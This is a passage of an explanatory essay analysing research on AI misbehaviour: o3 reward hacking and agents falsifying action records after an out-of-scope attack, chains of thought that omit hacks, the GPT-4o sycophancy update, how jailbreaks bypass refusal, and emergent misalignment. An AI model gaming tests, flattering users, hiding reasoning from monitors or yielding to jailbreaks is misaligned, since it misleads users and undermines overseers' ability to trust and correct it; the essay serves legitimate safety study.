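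The evidence that training caused the behaviour is good but incomplete, because cheating could also become more common as models learn and get better at finding shortcuts. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need a comparison run in which the same shortcuts earned no reward. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it provides no independent check on this part of the account. OpenAI adds that it sometimes wants an agent to find clever shortcuts, which makes the intended function hard to specify.

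### The score itself, or habits that score well

Training records don't show whether a model works out what the grader rewards and aims for that, or only has habits that have tended to score well, such as looking for stored answers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in early and late versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers used training rather than instructions to change these beliefs because a model that read about the grader's preferences in its instructions might suspect a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only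 by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is strong evidence that o3 had come to aim at the grader's approval in tasks like this one, and that the tendency grew during training. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not depend on what the grader wants. A general wish to please would not explain why the late version broke its promise more often when it believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The test doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The strength of the trend also varied by task.

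*Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, investigates six settings in which models behave in worrying ways. It forms hypotheses from the models' written reasoning and tests them by changing the setting. It concludes that reward hacking is strategic in the most capable models but not in weaker ones. If this is right, the same hack can have different explanations in different models.

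Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the non-strategic kind. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at solving problems in general. Kimi had a set of practice problems to check its progress, and it often wrote their answers into its solution. When the researchers made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that Kimi had shown poor judgement and had not been reward hacking.

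That is the natural interpretation, since having to write a note gives a model no new reason to abandon a goal. But Kimi might also have taken the note as a sign that somebody was checking, and a model that wanted a high score would stop for that reason too. Researchers could test this by telling Kimi that nobody would read its notes. By contrast, o3 went on planning hacks after being told not to. That difference is suggestive, though a single instruction at the start is a weaker reminder than a note after every turn.

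Results from text-based games are mixed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that five recent models generally hacked more as the games got harder, as we would expect if they cheat when honest play is unlikely to succeed. When the models could remember earlier games, those that had hacked once tended to do it again. This may have been a habit, or they may have remembered that hacking worked.

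### When a hack is permitted

Whether a model's instructions allow a hack also affects what the model learns from it. Rogero reports that in experiments Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

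A more successful remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. If a model edits a test to make it pass when its instructions imply that it should repair the code, training rewards it for going against those instructions. If the instructions instead say that any way of passing the test is fine, the same edit earns the same reward, but the model had permission to make it and is less likely to learn that it should ignore what people want.

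Rogero cautions that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and have found gaps in it. Even so, the result shows a limit of training records as evidence. In both runs, editing the test was reinforced because it got a pass, yet the two models later behave differently in other situations. To predict what a model will do next, an investigator therefore needs to know what its instructions said as well as what earned the reward.

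### Penalising what a model writes

Much of the evidence about motives comes from written reasoning, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of its hacks in its reasoning at the start of training and 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common.

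In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The change matters most when an investigator finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a solution is a hack, and that the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions hacking. If models fail to mention 11.2 per cent of their hacks, finding no mention lowers the chance to about 10 per cent. If they fail to mention 36.4 per cent, it lowers the chance only to about 27 per cent. An explicit plan to cheat remains strong evidence of a hack in either case.

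Reasoning can also leave out a hack when nobody has penalised it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied four small models trained on coding tasks. Two of them left out or disguised about 30 per cent of their hacks in their reasoning, and the other two did so for nearly all of theirs. Omission was much more common than disguise. A small model that doesn't mention a hack may not be concealing it, because it may have learned to hack by habit, without reasoning. In one case of disguise, a model that had been told not to hack described its own hack as a way of preventing reward hacking.

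The agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably more candid in their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, and METR found no sign that the agents tried to falsify theirs, though they worked hard to falsify the records of their actions. Their admissions that the attack was out of scope are therefore good evidence that they knew it was. METR also found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, but this is weaker evidence that they didn't aim to avoid it, since even candid reasoning can leave things out.

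## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the standing instructions the model received before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

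Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### How the update got through

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report retraining the model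 without the new signal to measure its effect.

The update passed OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding and general behaviour, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update because users liked the model.

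The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied on users' ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to win approval would have done well in it.

A direct search might have caught the flattery easily. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them, then had an AI investigator question them. The investigator reliably spotted flattery in ordinary conversation, but it identified deference to users' opinions in only 17 of 64 attempts.

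### Three explanations

On the malfunction reading, the model failed at its function of informing and advising people. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the update failed at its intended function. The simplest cause would be that the model could not tell that the user was wrong.

On the different-goal interpretation, the model pursued approval instead of accuracy and was good at winning it. OpenAI's first account called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", which suggests that the model had a more accurate assessment than the one it gave, but neither account offers evidence of that.

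A third possibility is that a model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight, as a junior doctor might with a patient's self-diagnosis. This is also a malfunction, because the model is misjudging evidence rather than pursuing a different goal. The remedy would differ from the one for ignorance, since teaching the model more facts might not help it judge whom to believe.

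### What the ratings rewarded

Much of the early evidence about ratings comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 per cent. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

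Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, which stood in for human raters during training, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was difficult because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

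*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the preference for agreement is weak on average. It examined three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma's team used. In that collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact.

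The results behind these averages vary widely. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries to study diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points, meaning that raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

A preference that is weak on average can still have a strong effect on some questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mathematically. In a simple case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake earns the same reward, and every correction earns the same reward. Training then changes the odds of agreeing as follows:

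Odds after training = odds before training × e^(βd)

Here d is the reward for agreement minus the reward for correction, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with mistakes 20 per cent of the time, and agreement earns 1 point more than correction. Agreement rises to about 40 per cent with β = 1 and about 65 per cent with β = 2. If correction earns 1 point more instead, agreement falls to about 8 per cent with β = 1. If agreement earns 1 point more but the model starts out agreeing only 1 per cent of the time, agreement rises to 2.7 per cent with β = 1, because training has little agreement to amplify.

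The researchers tested how often real rewards favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question and scoring them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

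The same researchers suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person asking the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this conjecture, but it would apply to the thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT.

AI graders can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as empathy. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on instructions that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

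If the model learned to flatter in the April update because flattery earned approval, then the flattery served the function that training reinforced, though not the one its developers intended. But we can't tell from the ratings whether the model aimed at approval or had only picked up habits that tended to earn it. The ratings also don't explain all sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

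### What a model registers when it agrees

Researchers can rule out ignorance as the cause of a wrong answer by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. The models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. That figure includes questions that the models could not have answered correctly alone. Many other studies avoid this problem by using only questions that a model gets right without the user's opinion.

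A model may also defend a false statement because it sincerely believes it. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests this possibility with false theorems. Qwen3-4B tried to prove these theorems when asked to, but when asked to prove the opposite, it tried to do that in 97.7 per cent of cases. It therefore had no firm belief that the theorems were true. The result is weaker evidence of a wish to please, since a model that simply follows instructions would do the same.

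*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) also looked for the correct answer inside the model. It studied attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text, in twelve open models. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also did so when a user pressed the model to agree with one. Pandey then silenced these heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B. The rate at which it agreed with users' mistakes rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with users' mistakes.

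Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. Wang and colleagues, who tracked which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each layer, found something slightly different. The model came to favour the correct answer in the later layers when the prompt contained no opinion, but never developed a strong preference for it when the prompt contained one. The two findings could both be right, because a model can carry a signal that a claim is false without strongly favouring the correct answer.

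The written reasoning may not reveal this conflict. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes using a reasoning model's internal activity to predict how strongly, at the end of each sentence, the model leaned towards the user's wrong answer. For one model, the predictions accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in this leaning, and the internal activity contained information about sycophancy that the words did not.

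These results make ignorance an unlikely explanation in the cases studied, but they don't show that the models were trying to please anyone. The junior doctor may also notice that the patient's diagnosis doesn't fit the symptoms and still give it too much weight.

### The same mistake from a user and a stranger

Changing who suggests a wrong answer can help distinguish pleasing the user from trusting claims too readily. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without any suggested answers. It then answers them again after a user confidently suggests a wrong answer to each, and a third time after the user reports that a stranger confidently suggested the same wrong answers.

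| Correct alone | Correct after a wrong user | Correct after a wrong stranger | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 48 | The model doesn't know many of the answers |
| 90 | 60 | 88 | It defers to the user in particular |
| 90 | 60 | 60 | It gives too much weight to anybody's claim |
| 90 | 60 | 75 | Some of each |

In the last row, the model gives 15 fewer correct answers when anyone makes a wrong claim, and another 15 fewer when the claim comes from the user.

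Some movement towards a user's answer can be reasonable, so the test needs a standard for how much is too much. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that the answer is A and thinks B, C and D equally unlikely. A user says B. If users are right about such questions 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other answers, then by Bayes' rule the model should become 75 per cent sure of A and about 19 per cent sure of B, so it should still answer A. B would become the better answer only if users were right more than 90 per cent of the time. *Pander Score* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by using questions on which the user is very unlikely to know anything that the model doesn't.

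Wang and colleagues compared how often models agreed with an expert user who said "I believe" and how often they agreed with a reported belief of another expert. The models agreed with the user more often, by 13.6 per cent on average, which suggests some special deference to users. The users' claimed expertise made almost no difference. This counts against the idea that the models were weighing evidence, because a professor's opinion should then have moved them more than a beginner's.

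Newer models do respond to the expertise of someone other than the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions each model could answer correctly alone. The models followed a wrong claim more often when it came from the user than from a stranger or friend, but far more often when it came from an expert or a textbook. When the user and a credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user. This resembles the last row of the table, with some extra deference to the user added to a general tendency to accept what the prompt contains.

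The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's mistake influenced the answers about equally in both cases. Further checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers and could use this information when points depended on it.

This is evidence against the explanation that the model works out how to please its audience. It is weaker evidence against a habit of pleasing, which could persist without an audience, just as o3 kept cheating in tests that gave it no reward. The instructions in both cases also told the models that only factual accuracy would affect their score, which may have weakened any attempt to win approval.

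If sycophancy comes from trusting claims too readily, reducing it may make models worse at accepting corrections. The same study found signs of this on a set of questions. For half of them, a model had answered wrongly and the suggested answer was right. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5.

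The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models. Using examples of sycophancy, they identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. The models deferred to users less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept correct information from experts and tools. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, they found about a third of the same weights, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they used fresh examples of sycophancy. Deferring to users and accepting information from reliable sources therefore depend on some of the same weights, but there may also be a separate tendency to defer to users.

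### Agreement and praise

Giving too much weight to evidence could explain why a model accepts a wrong answer, but it explains flattery poorly. A user who asks for comments on a poem and says "I wrote this" has given no evidence that the poem is good. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that assistants in 2023 gave more positive feedback when users said they had written or liked a piece, and more negative feedback when they said they disliked it.

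Agreement and praise also seem to have different mechanisms. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found distinct patterns in a model's internal activity when it agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one or praised the user. Adding the pattern for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims but barely changed how often it praised users or agreed with true claims. Adding the pattern for praise increased praise with little effect on agreement. The results held in models from different families.

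Flattery was a large part of the complaint about GPT-4o. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that removing the weights behind factual sycophancy also reduced excessive praise or validation of users' opinions. So even if their explanation is right about wrong answers to exam questions, it may not account for what went wrong in April 2025. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of people's work, which a test of factual agreement would miss.

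### Whether a tendency to please is a goal

Sycophancy varies a great deal between current models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, so at the bottom of the range there is hardly any sycophancy to explain.

The models also agreed inappropriately more often when a user seemed closed to disagreement (34.2 per cent of the time on average) than when the user seemed open to it (14.0 per cent). Placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

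These differences could indicate a goal. Someone who wants approval will agree with a person who hates being contradicted and be franker with one who welcomes criticism. A model that pursued approval should adjust in the same way, so a tendency that varies between users may be more goal-like than one that is the same for everybody.

A single fixed goal could also produce sycophancy on some topics and much less on others. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical theory in which a model's goal is to look reliable and users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. The model can then gain by moving its answers towards what the user already believes. How far it moves them depends on how its actual reliability on the topic compares with its advertised reliability.

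A collection of habits could produce the same patterns. Chatbot Arena raters rewarded agreement with false moral claims much more than agreement with some other kinds of claim, so a model trained on such ratings might learn a different response to each kind. It might also learn to soften its answers whenever a user sounds defensive, without representing what the user will approve of.

Researchers could test whether a model has a goal or a set of habits by changing what wins approval. Suppose a user says that she gives a thumbs-up only to answers that find a mistake in her work, then submits a proof with no mistakes. An honest model would say that the proof is correct, and so would a model with a habit of agreeing or praising. A model whose goal was her approval might invent a mistake. OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o within days and did not report a test of this kind in either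 of its accounts of the update.

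## Jailbroken chatbots

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. People who write jailbreaks usually know that the model would refuse a plain request, so they present it differently. The jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever goes wrong must lie in how the model handles that one input.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested 30 attack methods on chatbots including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Without an attack, GPT-4 refused 30 of 32 harmful requests and Claude refused all of them. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 further requests, and at least one worked on 96 per cent of the requests for GPT-4 and 99 per cent for Claude. Developers have since replaced those models, but Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, report that attacks still get past the safety training of frontier models.

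The jailbroken answers often seemed informative and accurate. Like the CoinRun agent that ran skilfully past the coin, a jailbroken chatbot keeps its abilities. If any part of it has malfunctioned, it is probably whatever makes it refuse requests.

### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues call their first explanation competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other two aims. For example, one set of harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer got GPT-4 to comply with 8 of the 32 requests. When the researchers reversed the meaning of those instructions, GPT-4 complied with none, so the extra text alone did not cause the compliance.

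The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. When the requests were disguised in one such form, GPT-4 complied with 34 per cent of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3 per cent, because it mostly failed to understand them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

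In a jailbreak that exploits competing objectives, the attacker sets two behaviours that training rewarded, following instructions and refusing, against each other, and both seem to be working. But the developers wanted refusal to take priority, so something in the model had the intended function of settling such conflicts in favour of refusal. If training included many of these conflicts and rewarded refusal each time, then settling them that way is also a reinforced function, and a jailbreak exposes a malfunction in it. If training included hardly any, the model never acquired that reinforced function, and the failure is closer to a mismatch.

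Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to the training objective itself. The method behind GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT rewarded good answers but penalised the model for moving too far from the original text predictor. Refusing therefore always carried some penalty, and a model that sometimes fails to refuse may be striking the balance that training favoured.

Mismatched generalisation fits the idea of a mismatch better, though still imperfectly. Lactase production causes trouble because it stops on schedule, whereas the refusal mechanism doesn't respond to a disguised request. The immune system is a closer comparison, because it may not respond at first to an unfamiliar virus even though it isn't defective.

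Whether the refusal mechanism malfunctioned when GPT-4 answered a disguised harmful request also depends on how we describe the mechanism's function, as it did with the frog and the lead pellet. The training record fits two descriptions. The mechanism failed if its function is to refuse harmful requests, but not if its function is to refuse requests that resemble those in safety training, because the disguised request did not resemble them.

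### Recognising harm and refusing

A language model represents each word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, and found a direction in each model that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with most kinds of harmful request, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

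Later work complicates this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. *Minionese* (2026) describes other work that found families of directions that can control refusal.

The yoga answer leaves open whether the direction made the model think yoga was harmful or only made it refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the two separately. At the last word fragment of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after some standard formatting, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests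 at the first point and other accepted requests at the second.

To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues gave models harmless requests, each followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader commenting on the researchers' post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only trigger words that express refusal. This weakens the claim that the refusal direction represents a decision, but the harmfulness direction still changed the models' answers about harm.

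Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high. Chua and colleagues looked for this pattern in three types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and also measured the signals while the model wrote its answer.

| Type of attack | Harm signal before answering | Refusal signal before answering | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a character | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
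| Rewrites the request to seem acceptable | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguises the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

"Jailbreak" therefore covers at least three different internal events, and a single verdict is unlikely to fit them all. In the puzzling middle row, the model answered even though its refusal signal was active, so whatever that signal represents, it doesn't guarantee a refusal.

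### What follows if the model recognises the harm

If a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful, the attacker has not deceived it about the harm. The cause lies somewhere between recognition and response, and could be a malfunction or a different goal. A smoke alarm with a cut wire detects smoke but doesn't sound, which is a malfunction. A guard who recognises a thief and lets him in may be working for the thief. Both detect the problem and fail to act on it, so we can't tell from the harm signal alone which one the model resembles.

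Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together. Attacks then succeeded less than a quarter as often on average, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. We would expect this if the problem had been a weak connection between the two signals. But the training also taught the models to write explicit refusals to harmful requests, which would make a model with a different goal refuse more often too.

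The signal may also mean less than its name suggests. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that these directions can track superficial wording instead of meaning. Even a signal that tracks meaning might only indicate that the subject is harmful. A crime novelist writing a poisoning scene knows that poisoning people is wrong but doesn't want anyone to be poisoned. A model that has interpreted a request as fiction could be in the same position.

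Zhao and colleagues say the models identify jailbreak prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse them. For some attacks, there is good evidence that the models identify the prompts as harmful. But the experiments didn't test whether the models weighed up the harm, so "decide" goes beyond the evidence.

### Playing another character

The novelist suggests a different explanation, that the model is competently playing a character who would answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a general version of this view. To predict text well, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds speak and act. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which users then talk to. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals to the Assistant, much as readers do to a character in a novel, even if attributing them to the underlying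 model is doubtful.

On this view, an attack that asks the model to play somebody else changes which character is speaking. The new character has different goals, so the different-goal reading is true of the character. The model is portraying that character well, which is what it learned to do in the first stage of its training.

On this view, however, attacks that use strings of apparent nonsense cause a malfunction. Marks and colleagues doubt that any plausible Assistant would be more willing to help with a crime because a request ended in gibberish. They think such strings exploit bugs in the model, which is still trying to portray the Assistant but does it badly, and they compare this to intoxicating a story's author. Allowing for such bugs also makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can blame a bug for any behaviour that suits no character.

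*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an intervention that offers some support. It identifies a direction in a model's activations that tracks how strongly the model is behaving as the Assistant, then keeps activations along that direction from falling below their typical level. This made attacks that try to change the model's character less successful, while scores on general tests stayed about the same.

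### When narrow training changes the character

Retrained models provide better evidence about characters. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. According to Nature Asia's summary, the model then produced insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

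*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that these models can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. They are therefore not simply jailbroken, since a model that had only lost its ability to refuse would comply with harmful requests and answer open-ended questions as well as before.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a tool that breaks a model's activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the training. They then turned the leading candidates up or down to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

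The most powerful feature was one labeled "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the retrained models behave better. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, which connects these jailbreaks to the retrained models' misalignment. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their chain of thought.

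Two later studies support the idea that the characters existed before the misaligning training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant pattern of activity before that training begins, so the training can't have created it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent by amplifying single features. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

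However, a feature can change behaviour without representing a goal. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) found that one feature produced both broad misalignment and excessive validation of users' beliefs more strongly than any other they tested. It was most active on heated political argument, and turning it up made the model's writing provocative and extreme. A malicious model and a flattering one would have little in common in their aims, but both may use exaggerated language.

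### Lost inhibitions or damaged machinery

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues for a rival explanation, that training on insecure code broke the controls OpenAI had added and the model went back to imitating people on the internet. The post describes a newly trained copy of the insecure-code model. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the copy proposed to make kindness mandatory and fund mental health research. When a user described herself as a devout Muslim and asked about God, it answered as though it were a Muslim too. The post also compares 100 responses from the retrained model with 100 from the original, and GPT-4o judged the retrained model's responses far more likely to be human.

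Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, replied that the authors had compared the insecure-code model with the wrong model. Training on secure code also makes GPT-4o less coherent, but doesn't make it misaligned. To explain the misalignment, the authors would need to show that the insecure-code model was more human-like than the secure-code one. They had already acknowledged that the secure-code result didn't fit their hypothesis neatly.

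Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence against one version of this explanation, that misalignment is only the absence of safety training. They tested a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that never had safety training. It should already have been broadly misaligned if that explanation were right, but its misalignment score was 7 per cent, because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did. The result doesn't rule out a wider loss, since even this model had learned to be a helpful assistant and could have lost that.

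The two explanations can both be partly right. Vetter and colleagues found that training that misaligned a model strengthened its features for deception and manipulation, and weakened those connected with safety and being an assistant.

A third possibility is that the model's ability to play characters deteriorates. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models from four families to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale was 19 per cent originally, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. The same character's answers also became less consistent when the questions were repeated. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge.

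This looks like a malfunction, because a model that plays characters well should be able to give them moderate opinions. But the secure-code models changed in the same direction, so much of the deterioration comes from retraining of any kind. Only the additional deterioration in the insecure-code models can help explain their misalignment. A model could also have both a damaged ability to play characters and a darker default character.

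### How the retrained models describe themselves

A model that has taken on a villainous character might describe itself as a villain. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated how honest or dishonest, good or evil they were, among other qualities. On a scale where 1 is the most misaligned, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first training and fell to 0.19 after the retraining. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated harmfulness correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79.

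These ratings count against simple confusion, because the models' descriptions of themselves broadly matched what they did. But a model that has learned to give wrong answers may call itself harmful because "harmless" would be the right answer. This could explain part of the trivia models' average self-rating of 0.62. It is a less plausible explanation for the models trained on insecure code, which still rated themselves at 0.36.

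The ratings are also not reliable enough to replace other tests. After corrective training, the smallest code model rated itself as less harmful, although its measured harmfulness had risen slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

### A picked lock or a willing helper

A jailbroken chatbot is like a picked lock, which works as designed even as it lets a burglar in. The owner blames the burglar, or perhaps the design. The comparison fits best when the attack hides the harm. The chatbot is then also like a bank clerk who pays out on a good forgery. She does her job as well as her information allows, and she does not share the forger's goal.

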